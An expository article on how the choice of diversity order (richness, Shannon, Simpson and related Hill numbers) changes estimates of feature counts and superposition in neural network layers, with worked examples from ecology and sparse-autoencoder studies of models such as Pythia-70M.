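# How the Choice of Diversity Order Changes Feature Counts in Neural Networks

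## What a feature count is and what the order does

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer has a fixed number of neurons, and for each input, every neuron outputs one number, its activation. The activations of a layer with N neurons form a vector in an N-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, want to know how many distinct properties of the input a layer represents. A feature count is an estimate of that number.

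Ecologists have a similar problem with species. A forest may hold fifty species of tree, two of which make up nearly all the trunks. Whether to count fifty species or roughly two depends on how much the rare ones should matter. Ecologists make that choice by setting a parameter, called the order, which selects one formula from a family. The formulas require only a list of proportions, and people who count features in neural networks use several of them, often under other names.

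### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". The usual model, the linear representation hypothesis, assigns each feature a direction in activation space. The layer's activation vector is then approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present in the input. This assumption does not always hold. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites temporal concepts that networks arrange in a circle.

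Counting features would be easy if each had its own neuron, but layers have thousands of dimensions and networks seem to represent millions of concepts (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). A space of N dimensions has at most N mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer represents more than N features, some of their directions must overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named this superposition and produced it in small networks, though they thought it was very unclear how much of the result carried over to real networks.

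An example from Shi and colleagues' survey shows how superposition can work. Two neurons represent three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths of the three features. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when no feature is present. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once.

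A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions still do not overlap. A feature count must therefore use directions rather than neurons.

### Two routes to a list of shares

The features of a trained network are usually unknown, and researchers have to estimate them from activations. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It takes in a layer's activation vector x, which has N entries, and computes a longer vector z with D entries:

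z = ReLU(Wx + b)

It then puts out a reconstruction of x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

The directions d₁ to d_D form the dictionary, and each one is a latent. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. The penalty drives most entries of z to zero on any one input, so only a few latents combine to approximate each activation vector. Researchers treat each latent as a candidate feature.

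To count features, Bereska and colleagues first run the autoencoder on many samples. They sum each latent's activation over all the samples and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share of activation. Shares of firings could be used instead, where a latent fires on a sample if its activation is not zero. A latent that fires often but weakly has a large share of firings and a small share of activation, so the two measures can give different shares before any order is chosen.

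The covariance spectrum can be computed without a second network. The researcher records the layer's activations on many inputs, subtracts each neuron's mean, and averages the product of the activations for every pair of neurons. This gives an N-by-N covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation, and its eigenvalues, which make up the spectrum, are the variances along those directions. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all eigenvalues to get its share. If two neurons each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

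Either way, the researcher ends up with non-negative numbers that add to 1, but the numbers need not describe the same thing. The covariance matrix of N neurons has at most N non-zero eigenvalues, so no count based on it can exceed N. Bereska and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried an eigenvalue method for sorting out latents that fire together, because the method cannot detect superposition beyond the layer's width. If the three features in the plane are present one at a time, each on a third of the inputs and at strength 1, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane. The spectrum then gives two shares of one half, while an autoencoder that had found the three directions would give three shares of one third. Both lists describe the same activations accurately, but their counts differ at every order.

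In toy models, the experimenter builds the features and so does not need to estimate them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the length of the vector that the model assigns to each known feature. A length near zero means that the model does not represent the feature.

### The formula

A count compresses the list of shares into one number. The ecologist Mark Hill introduced the family now in use in 1973, building on a set of entropies that Alfréd Rényi had published in 1961; Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, sets out the mathematics. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the count at order q is

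D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where the sum runs over the non-zero shares. Ecologists call D(q) a Hill number or an effective number.

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) explains the formula as the reciprocal of an average share. If the average share is one fifth, there are effectively five types. Raising each share to the power q−1, weighting the results by the shares themselves, and adding them gives Σ pᵢ^q. Raising this sum to the power 1/(q−1) undoes the earlier power and gives an average share, whose reciprocal is D(q). The order q determines only which kind of average is used.

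At order 0 every non-zero share contributes 1 to the sum, and the count is the number of types present.

The exponent 1/(1−q) is undefined at q = 1, but the count has a limit there. The logarithm of the count is ln(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1−q). The numerator and denominator both go to zero as q approaches 1, so by L'Hôpital's rule the fraction approaches −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. This is the Shannon entropy H, which measures uncertainty about the type of a randomly drawn item. The order-1 count is therefore e^H.

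The order-2 count is 1/Σ pᵢ², where the sum is the chance that two random draws, with replacement, give the same type. The count is therefore the expected number of pairs drawn to get a match. As q grows without limit, the largest share dominates and the count tends to 1 divided by that share. Ecologists generally avoid negative orders because, with unequal shares, they give counts larger than the number of types present.

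When k types have equal shares of 1/k, the sum is k × k^(−q), or k^(1−q), and the outer exponent turns it back into k. Order 1 also gives k, since the entropy is then ln k. The count at any order is therefore in units of equally common types. A count of 18.2 means slightly more diversity, measured at that order, than 18 equally common types would have.

Leinster proves that the count falls as the order q rises, unless all the non-zero shares are equal, in which case it stays constant. A higher order gives larger shares more weight in the average, so the average share rises and its reciprocal, the count, falls.

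### An example by hand

Suppose an autoencoder has three active latents with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last column of the table adds a fourth latent with a share of 0.001 and scales down the other three shares proportionally so that all four sum to 1.

| Order | Working | Average share | Count | Count with the rare latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | three non-zero shares | 0.333 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | H = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.030; then e^H | 0.357 | 2.80 | 2.82 |
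| 2 | 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 1/0.38 | 0.380 | 2.63 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 1/√(0.125 + 0.027 + 0.008) = 1/√0.16 | 0.400 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| ∞ | 1/0.5 | 0.500 | 2 | 2.00 |

The rare latent adds a whole unit at order 0, and would do so even if its share were a millionth, but it adds almost nothing at the other orders. Leinster gives the great apes as a real example. There are eight species, but humans make up 99.99 per cent of the individuals, so the order-0 count is 8 while the order-2 count is barely above 1.

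A count at any single order also leaves out information about the shares. The lists (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) both have a count of 2 at order infinity, though one has two types and the other three. The curve of D(q) against q, called the diversity profile, determines all the shares but not which type has which share. Profiles of different systems can cross, and then which system has more features depends on the order. Ecologists still disagree about whether to prefer any one order.

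### Entropies are not counts

Many papers report only an entropy. In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), the ecologist Lou Jost argued that this habit had misled his field for decades. Shannon entropy is 3 bits for a community of eight equally common species and 4 bits for one of sixteen, so doubling the number of species raises the entropy by only a third. The Gini–Simpson index, which is 1 minus the sum of squared shares, rises even less, from 0.875 to 0.9375. Jost compared entropy to the radius of a sphere, which is a good index of the volume but dangerous to use in place of the volume in an equation.

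An index can be converted to a count by solving for the number of equally common types that would produce the same value. For the three latents above, the sum of squares is 0.38, the Gini–Simpson index is 0.62 and the order-2 Rényi entropy is 0.97. All three convert to 2.63. Jost shows that indices built from the same Σ pᵢ^q always convert to the same number, so the count depends only on the order and the shares.

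If we split every type into two equal halves and count the halves as separate types, the effective number D(q) doubles at every order, whereas the Shannon entropy rises by only one bit. Ecologists want this doubling for real species, but it is less clearly desirable when an autoencoder does the splitting.

### One quantity, several names

The same four formulas turn up across several fields, and each field has its own vocabulary.

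| Order | Formula | In ecology | On a covariance spectrum | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of non-zero shares | species richness | rank | – |
| 1 | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | exponential of Shannon entropy | effective rank, soft rank | perplexity (language modelling) |
| 2 | 1/Σ pᵢ² | inverse Simpson index | participation ratio, hard rank | effective number of parties (political science) |
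| ∞ | 1/(largest pᵢ) | Berger–Parker index | stable rank | – |

The participation ratio is usually written as the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For the eigenvalues 3 and 1, this is 16/10, or 1.6. Using their shares of the total gives the same result, 1/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6. Stable rank in the table means the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest one. Some ecologists use "Berger–Parker index" for the largest share rather than its reciprocal.

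The terms "hard" and "soft" rank come from Jha and Reagen, who use the participation ratio to count dominant directions and the entropy version to pick up the tail of the spectrum. *Emergent phases of superposition* takes the participation ratio of the lengths of feature vectors and calls it the effective number of represented features. Bereska and colleagues call the order-1 count of their latents "effective features". So two papers can report an effective number of features while using different orders and different shares.

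"Effective rank" is the name most likely to mislead. It normally means the order-1 count, but *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an order-2 quantity computed from the strengths of a network's connections and divided by the number of neurons. Two counts with the same name can also use different shares. The singular values of the centred activations are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so using them instead of the eigenvalues makes the shares more even and the count higher. For a network with eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the order-2 count is 1.6 when computed from the eigenvalues and 1.87 when computed from the singular values.

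## When two orders rank the same layers differently

Leinster proves that a diversity profile, the curve of a layer's count against the order, is continuous. So if one layer has the higher count at order 0 and the other at order 2, their profiles must cross somewhere in between, and the ranking reverses at each crossing.

### Three invented layers

Suppose layer A has 100 features with a share of 0.01 each. Layer B has one feature with a share of 0.2 and 800 with 0.001 each. Layer C has 25 features with 0.036 each and 1,000 with 0.0001 each. In each layer the shares add up to 1.

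The order-0 counts are simply the numbers of features: 100, 801 and 1,025.

For order 1 we need the entropies:

- A: ln 100 = 4.605
- B: 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.8 × 6.908 = 5.848
- C: 0.9 × 3.324 + 0.1 × 9.210 = 3.913

Their exponentials are 100, 347 and 50. For order 2 we need the sums of squared shares:

- A: 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01
- B: 0.04 + 800 × 0.000001 = 0.0408
- C: 25 × 0.001296 + 1,000 × 0.00000001 = 0.03241

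The reciprocals are 100, 24.5 and 30.9.

| Layer | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | **100** | **100** |
| B | 801 | **347** | 24.5 |
| C | **1,025** | 50 | 30.9 |

C has the most features at order 0, B at order 1 and A at order 2. Solving numerically for the orders at which two layers have equal counts gives the full set of rankings:

| Range of orders | Ranking, highest count first |
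|---|---|
| 0 to 0.12 | C, B, A |
| 0.12 to 0.71 | B, C, A |
| 0.71 to 1.41 | B, A, C |
| 1.41 to 1.85 | A, B, C |
| above 1.85 | A, C, B |

Five of the six possible rankings of the three layers occur as the order changes. The counts for B and C cross twice, at orders 0.12 and 1.85, so C has the higher count at both order 0 and order 2. A researcher who reported only those two orders would miss that B has about seven times as many features as C at order 1.

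The layers are invented, and we would have to measure trained networks to know whether they have similar shares. Double crossings seem to be uncommon in ecology. Leinster writes that profiles from field data typically cross at most once, although in principle they can cross any number of times.

### Why the rankings change

C's thousand rare features hold only a tenth of the total, but they make up 98 per cent of C's order-0 count because order 0 counts each feature once, whatever its share.

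At order 1 it matters how much of the total the rare features hold between them. Leinster's chain rule makes this exact. Divide the features into groups and add up the shares in each group. The order-1 count of the whole layer is then the order-1 count of the group totals, multiplied by each group's own count raised to the power of its total. B has a group of one feature with a total of 0.2 and a group of 800 with a total of 0.8. The list (0.2, 0.8) has an order-1 count of 1.65, which gives

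1.65 × 1^0.2 × 800^0.8 = 1.65 × 1 × 210 = 347

and for C the same rule gives

1.38 × 25^0.9 × 1,000^0.1 = 1.38 × 18.1 × 2.0 = 50

B's 800 rare features multiply its count by 210. C has more rare features, but they account for only a tenth of the total, so they at most double its count.

At order 2, a single dominant feature can limit the count. A feature with share s adds s² to the sum of squares, and no other feature can reduce that sum, so the count is at most 1/s². B's largest share is 0.2, so its order-2 count of 24.5 is already close to the limit of 25. If each of B's rare features split in half, the order-0 count would rise to 1,601 and the order-1 count to 603, but the order-2 count would rise only to 24.8.

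So if one feature has more than a tenth of a layer's total, the layer has a lower order-2 count than A, however many other features it has. The bound also applies to covariance spectra. If half of a layer's variance lies along one direction, its participation ratio is at most 4, regardless of how many neurons the layer has.

For any order q above 1, the count cannot exceed s^(−q/(q−1)). When s = 0.2, this ceiling is 5 at order infinity, 25 at order 2, 125 at order 1.5 and nearly 49 million at order 1.1. Order 1 has no ceiling, so a layer with one dominant feature and a great many rare ones can have a very high count at order 1 and a low one at order 2, as B does.

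### A condition that rules reversals out

Some pairs of layers have the same ranking at every order, and we can show this without computing any counts. Let P and R be two layers' lists of shares, each sorted from largest to smallest, with zeros added to the shorter list until the lengths match. If, for every k, the k largest shares of P sum to no more than the k largest shares of R, then R majorizes P. P is then at least as even as R, and its count is at least as high at every order.

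The reason is a standard result in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Majorization ordering*. If R majorizes P, then summing any continuous convex function (one that curves upwards, like x²) over the shares gives at least as large a total for R as for P. Above order 1, x^q is convex, so R has the larger sum, and because the exponent 1/(1−q) is negative, the larger sum gives the smaller count. Between orders 0 and 1, x^q curves downwards, so R has the smaller sum, and because the exponent is positive, R again has the smaller count. Order 1 works the same way with x ln x, which is convex. At order 0, P's running total cannot reach 1 before R's does, so P has at least as many features.

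The check requires only the running totals. For the three layers, some of them are:

| Number of largest shares added | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.036 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.216 |
| 25 | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.299 | 0.908 |
| 801 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| 1,025 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In each pair of layers, each layer has the lower total in some row, so neither majorizes the other. A's largest share is the smallest of the three, so A ranks first at order infinity, but it has the fewest features, so it ranks last at order 0. These two orders are enough to prove that A's ranking against both B and C reverses. They don't show a reversal between B and C, because C has a smaller largest share and more features than B, and so ranks ahead of it at both orders.

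Ecologists call comparisons of this kind diversity ordering. Tóthmérész, in *DivOrd 1.50*, a 1993 description of a computer program for diversity ordering, credits Patil and Taillie with recognising in 1979 that a family of indices can order communities. One community counts as more diverse than another only if its profile is nowhere lower, and two communities whose profiles cross are "non-comparable". Patil and Taillie thought such cases inevitable because an index reduces a community's many dimensions to one. One of the program's methods, the right-tail-sum plot, shows how much of the total remains after removing species one by one, starting with the most common. That remainder is 1 minus the running total, so the plot is the majorization check upside down.

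Tóthmérész illustrates diversity ordering with three made-up communities of 100 individuals each:

| Individuals per species | Running totals | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 29, 28, 5, 5 | 33, 62, 90, 95, 100 | 5 | 3.98 | 3.62 |
| 42, 30, 10, 8, 5, 5 | 42, 72, 82, 90, 95, 100 | 6 | 4.29 | 3.47 |
| 32, 21, 16, 12, 9, 6, 4 | 32, 53, 69, 81, 90, 96, 100 | 7 | 5.78 | 5.01 |

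The seven-species community has the lowest running total at each step until the others reach 100, so it is the most diverse at every order. The running totals of the five-species and six-species communities cross at the third step, and their diversity ranking reverses between orders 1 and 2.

Running totals can reveal a crossing that is easy to miss when profiles are plotted. Tóthmérész reduces the most common species of the five-species community from 33 individuals to 29. The new profile crosses that of the seven-species community, but only at an order above 15, where the crossing is almost impossible to see on a graph. The running totals show it by the second species. The five-species community has the lower total for one species, 0.302 against 0.32, but the higher total for two, 0.604 against 0.53. A crossing at such a high order hardly matters for feature counts, since the usual measures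 use either orders up to 2 or order infinity.

### Why failing the check proves nothing

Majorization guarantees the same ranking at every order, but the converse is false. Running totals can cross even when the profiles do not. A convenient example comes from quantum physics, where majorization determines which entangled states can be turned into which others. Jonathan and Plenio, in *Entanglement-assisted local manipulation of pure quantum states*, use the lists (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The four-entry list has the lower total after one share, 0.4 against 0.5, and the higher total after two, 0.8 against 0.75. Neither list majorizes the other. Yet the four-entry list has the higher count at every order:

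| List | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 3.30 | 2.94 | 2.5 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2 |

To see that no order in between breaks the pattern, split every entry of both lists into two parts, in the ratio 60 to 40. The four-entry list turns into two entries each of 0.24, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.04. The three-entry list turns into 0.30 and 0.20, followed by two entries each of 0.15 and 0.10. The running totals are now:

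| Number of largest shares added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer list | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Shorter list | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the split, the totals of the longer list never exceed those of the shorter one, so majorization holds and the longer list has at least as high a count at every order. Leinster shows that a split like this multiplies a list's count by the count of the splitting ratio, here (0.6, 0.4). At any given order, both lists are multiplied by the same factor, so their ranking was the same before the split.

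When two lists have different lengths, the longer one has the strictly higher count at every positive order exactly when some splitting ratio, possibly with many parts, makes the shorter list majorize it. This follows from a theorem by Klimesh and Turgut, in the form given by Streltsov (2026) in *Entanglement Catalysis Beyond the Asymptotic Rate*. Having the same ranking at every order is therefore a weaker condition than majorization.

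Tóthmérész, citing Patil and Taillie, wrote that all the ordering methods in the program were equivalent. But *Unifying and distinguishing diversity ordering methods for comparing communities* (Liu, Whittaker and colleagues, 2007) found that the existing methods fall into four groups that are not equivalent to one another. The group that contains majorization and the right-tail-sum plot is the most stringent, and Liu and colleagues recommend the plot for practical use. If the plot ranks one layer as more diverse than another, that ranking holds at all orders. If it can't rank them, one still has to compute the profiles.

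### How often field data reverse

Tóthmérész describes a reversal in a sandy grassland in eastern Hungary, part of which was moderately grazed by cattle. The grazed part had 36 plant species and the ungrazed part had 33, with 30 species in common. The Shannon entropy, corrected for sampling, was 2.23 in the grazed part and 2.28 in the ungrazed part, a small but statistically significant difference. These values convert to order-1 counts of 9.3 and 9.7. The grazed part was therefore more diverse at order 0 but less diverse at order 1.

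To find out how often profiles cross, Leinster used a survey of animals living in the seabed off southern Norway, Ellingsen's *Biodiversity of a continental shelf soft-sediment macrobenthos community* (2001). Ellingsen recorded 175 species at 16 sites across an area of 130 by 70 kilometres, and tabulated each site's diversity at orders 0, 1 and 2. The 16 sites form 120 pairs, and Leinster deduced from the table that the profiles cross in at least 53 of them, or 44 per cent. The true figure may be higher, because three orders are not enough to reveal every crossing. The sites had similar depths and sediment, so their diversities may have been close enough for small differences in the species' shares to change the ranking.

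Changing the order can also reverse a trend. Nagendra reported this for landscapes, where the types are kinds of land cover, in *Opposite trends in response for Shannon and Simpson indices of landscape diversity* (2002). Opposite trends at orders 1 and 2 are consistent with the mathematics, since crossing profiles produce them, although Morris, Caruso and colleagues (2014), in *Choosing and using diversity indices*, cite Nagendra's paper as evidence that indices do not always follow mathematically predicted patterns.

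Morris and colleagues found much more agreement between indices in their own data, which came from 60 grassland plots in three regions of Germany, all containing the herb *Plantago lanceolata*. Around these plants they measured the diversity of neighbouring plants, root fungi, arthropods above ground and, on 20 of the plots, insect larvae in the soil. They also measured the herb's genetic and chemical diversity. For each group they computed six indices: species richness, Shannon entropy, two versions of Simpson's index, the share of the most common type, and an evenness index equal to the order-2 count divided by richness. Apart from evenness, the indices generally correlated strongly with one another.

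They then tested whether diversity changed with the intensity of land use, a combined score for fertilising, mowing and grazing. Only plant diversity showed a clear relation:

| Index for plants | Order | Correlation with land use | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | 0 | −0.38 | 0.0029 |
| Shannon entropy | 1 | −0.37 | 0.0032 |
| 1/Σ pᵢ² | 2 | −0.36 | 0.0043 |
| 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 2 | −0.33 | 0.0089 |
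| Share of the commonest species | ∞ | +0.34 | 0.0086 |
| Evenness | – | −0.15 | 0.2650 |

The positive correlation for the most common species' share is consistent with the negative correlations, because a larger share for that species means lower diversity. From order 0 to order infinity, more intensive land use went with lower plant diversity, and the size of the correlation hardly changed.

Morris and colleagues ran six tests per group, so they required a P-value below 0.0083, and only the first three rows of the table meet that threshold. One Simpson index passes and the other narrowly fails, even though both are of order 2 and rank any two lists of shares identically, so the split does not show that the orders disagree. If the researchers had chosen any single index other than evenness in advance, they would have found a significant effect at the usual threshold of 0.05.

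Two indices can be strongly correlated and still rank many individual pairs differently. If their values across plots are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, they rank about one pair of plots in seven differently. In most of those pairs, the two plots have similar values on both indices. An average trend over 60 plots can hold despite these reversals, but a comparison between two particular layers may itself be reversed.

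The choice of index made more difference when Morris and colleagues modelled how the diversity of one group depended on that of another. They fitted the same network of links with each index in turn. The version using evenness fitted poorly. Only one link was significant in all the others, between higher plant diversity and lower chemical diversity in *Plantago lanceolata*. A link between plant and arthropod diversity was significant with richness and Shannon entropy, but not with the Simpson indices or the share of the most common type. Morris and colleagues conclude that rare species drive this link. The mechanism is plausible because low orders give rare species more weight, but a link can be significant at one order and not at another even if its strength is similar at both.

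## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Bereska and colleagues apply the order-1 count to networks ranging from toy models to a small language model. Their appendix gives Hill's formula for every order, but they draw their conclusions from the order-1 count. Arithmetic can partly show how much those conclusions depend on the choice of order, but fully settling the question would require new measurements.

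### From activations to features per neuron

Bereska and colleagues' number of effective features, F, is the order-1 count of the latents' shares of summed activation. For a layer with N neurons, their measure of superposition is

ψ = F/N

A layer with 64 neurons and 128 effective features has ψ = 2. F can't exceed D, the number of latents in the dictionary. In the adversarial training experiments, D is 4N, so ψ can't exceed 4.

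Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so superposition would begin when ψ exceeds 1. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns the average code length for symbols drawn one at a time, but a layer has to hold several features at once. Three features with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have F = 2.80, but giving each its own perpendicular direction takes three dimensions, however small the shares are. The number of directions needed is therefore the order-0 count. F is safer as a relative measure of how widely a layer spreads its activation over latents, and Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing values of F rather than reading them as literal counts.

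### Frequency, activation or squared activation

A latent's share can be based on summed squared activation, as well as on firings or summed activation. Suppose that over 100 tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model reads), latent X fires on 90 tokens at strength 1 and latent Y fires on 10 tokens at strength 3.

| Share based on | X | Y | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
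| Firings | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| Summed activation | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summed squared activation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The count at order 0 stays at 2 because a latent that fires at all has a non-zero share under every definition. At the other orders, the choice of definition can change which of two layers has the higher count. For example, suppose a second layer has two latents that fire on 70 and 30 tokens, always at strength 1. Its shares are 0.7 and 0.3 under all three definitions, and its counts are 1.84 at order 1 and 1.72 at order 2. The first layer has the lower count by firings and summed activation, but the higher count by squared activation.

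Bereska and colleagues measure each latent by its summed activation because the SAE's training penalty is proportional to that sum. The penalty makes latents compete for a limited amount of activation, so in their view a latent's share of the total reflects its value for reconstruction. They reject squared activation because it gives too much weight to outliers, and firing frequency because it ignores how strongly a latent fires.

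The link between activation and reconstruction is looser than this suggests. Take a latent whose direction has length 1, and let c be the projection onto that direction of whatever the other latents leave unexplained. If λ is the weight of the penalty, minimising the squared error plus λz gives

z = c − λ/2

as long as this is positive. The latent then reduces the squared error by c² − λ²/4, which is close to z² when λ is small. A latent at strength 3 removes about nine times as much squared error as one at strength 1. So summed activation measures what a latent costs under the penalty, and squared activation is nearer to what it contributes to the reconstruction. Both also depend on the lengths of the dictionary directions. If we double a direction's length and halve its latent's activation, the reconstruction stays the same, but the latent's summed activation halves.

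Firing frequency avoids that problem, but it counts weak activations the same as strong ones. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that ReLU can leave small positive activations in place. An activation of 0.001 counts as one firing, even though it adds almost nothing to summed activation.

Weighting latents by firing frequency also sets a minimum count. A latent fires at most once per token, so if k latents fire on the average token, no latent can have more than 1/k of the firings, and the count is at least k at every order. For example, with 50 active latents per token, the order-2 count is at least 50. Weighting by summed activation sets no such minimum, since one very strong latent can bring the count close to 1.

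*SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary for four language models and uses an order-2 count of selections to measure how many of the models use a given latent. If the models select it 40, 40, 10 and 10 times, the count is 2.9. A separate measure compares the models' summed activations on the latent, each divided by that model's total to remove differences in scale. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats latents as the vocabulary of a search engine. It sums each latent's activation over a document and by default takes the square root, because summed activations behave differently from word counts.

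### Tests on small networks

To validate the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that each compress 20 known features into 5 neurons. They varied feature sparsity from 0.001 to 0.999, then trained a 40-latent SAE on each model's activations. They could tell which features a toy model represents from its weights, so they computed reference values without an SAE. The values of ψ from the SAEs correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94. The older measure, the sum of squared weights per neuron, worked on the toy models' own weights but failed on the SAEs' weights, where it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

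This is good evidence that an SAE can recover differences in superposition when the true features are known. It is not evidence that order 1 is better than other orders, because Bereska and colleagues did not repeat the test at order 0 or 2. The correlation could be high even if every value of ψ were too high or too low by the same factor.

They next checked whether F keeps growing with the size of the dictionary. The test network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three tasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of four particular bits is odd or even. They varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1, F levelled off. With 0.01 it kept growing, which they attribute to latents splitting, and with 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. F therefore depends on the SAE's settings, so only counts made with the same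 settings are comparable.

On the same tasks, Bereska and colleagues measured the effect of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. F fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to 50 per cent, and it fell most sharply in narrow networks. One might expect more superposition instead, because dropout makes networks spread each feature over several neurons. They suggest that the redundant copies take up capacity and leave room for fewer features.

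Two further experiments used algorithmic tasks. The first used transformers compiled from short programs that reverse or sort a sequence, and compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The reversal program began with 45 dimensions but only 12 effective features, and the sorting program had 10 effective features. Compression raised ψ from about 0.3 to 1. After that, F fell along with the number of dimensions, and eventually the model stopped working. Transformers trained from scratch behaved the same way. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so they lack the sparsity that superposition needs.

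The second experiment concerned grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly gets unseen ones right. The network learned to add two numbers modulo 53 from 40 per cent of all pairs. F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. During training, F also correlated with the local learning coefficient, an independent measure of a model's complexity (r = 0.908). The reported p-value is below 0.001, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because the data are checkpoints from a run with one random seed, and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

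### The layers of Pythia-70M

The largest language model that Bereska and colleagues measured is Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters and six layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. SAEs with 32,768 latents already existed for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, each of which has 512 dimensions.

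The MLP blocks had the highest counts and the attention blocks the lowest. The counts rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again before falling at the end. They peaked in the second MLP block, MLP 1, where about 21,000 latents fired on a sample of 20,000 texts. This order-0 count is nearly four times the order-1 count, F, which was 5,600.

However, a figure caption gives the peak in MLP 1 as 10,000 effective features, or 20 times the number of neurons (512). The main text also gives the factor of 20, which matches 10,000 (10,000/512 is 19.5) but not 5,600 (5,600/512 is 10.9). The paper has no other figures that would show which number is right.

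The discrepancy matters more at order 2. Bereska and colleagues report that the importance of latents follows a power law. Suppose that the r-th largest share is exactly proportional to r^(−a), and that 21,000 latents fire. We can then solve for the exponent a that gives each reported value of F, and compute the order-2 count:

| Reported F | Exponent a | Order-2 count | Order-2 count per neuron |
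|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 0.79 | about 480 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | about 1,700 | 3.4 |

With the lower figure, the layer has eleven times as many features as neurons at order 1 and slightly fewer features than neurons at order 2. With the higher figure, it has more features than neurons at both orders. Real shares only approximate a power law, and the order-2 count depends heavily on the few largest shares, so these counts are illustrations, not estimates. They show that ψ can be well above 1 at one order but not at another.

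### Rare, dead and dense latents

A power law means that a few latents are very common and most are rare. Clavié and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained to retrieve documents. Their SAEs had 32,768 latents, with 16 active on each token. The latents' frequencies across a collection of documents were roughly Zipfian, like those of words. Under an exact Zipf's law, the r-th most common latent has 1/r of the frequency of the first. The count would then be 32,768 at order 0, about 1,500 at order 1, and about 73 at order 2.

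The table uses a hypothetical layer to show which diversity order each kind of latent affects. The first row has 1,000 latents with equal shares of activation. Each later row makes one change to the first row and rescales the original shares so that the total remains 1.

| Change | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Add 1,000 latents that never fire | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
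| Add 1,000 rare latents with 1% of activation between them | 2,000 | 1,058 | 1,020 |
| Add one latent with 10% of activation | 1,001 | 694 | 93 |

Latents that never fire are called dead. In Pythia's MLP 1, about 11,800 latents are dead, or 36 per cent of the dictionary, although some might fire on a larger sample. Dead latents do not affect the count at any order, as long as the researcher counts only latents that fire rather than all dictionary entries.

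Readers can easily mistake the size of a dictionary for a property of the network. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports 82,525 features across the 18 layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Each layer has 1,152 dimensions and an average of 4,585 features, about four times its width. The paper instead compares the total for all 18 layers with the width of one, and concludes that the model compresses its features more than 70-fold. Only about half of the features matched a known biological category, so the number of biological concepts is uncertain even at order 0.

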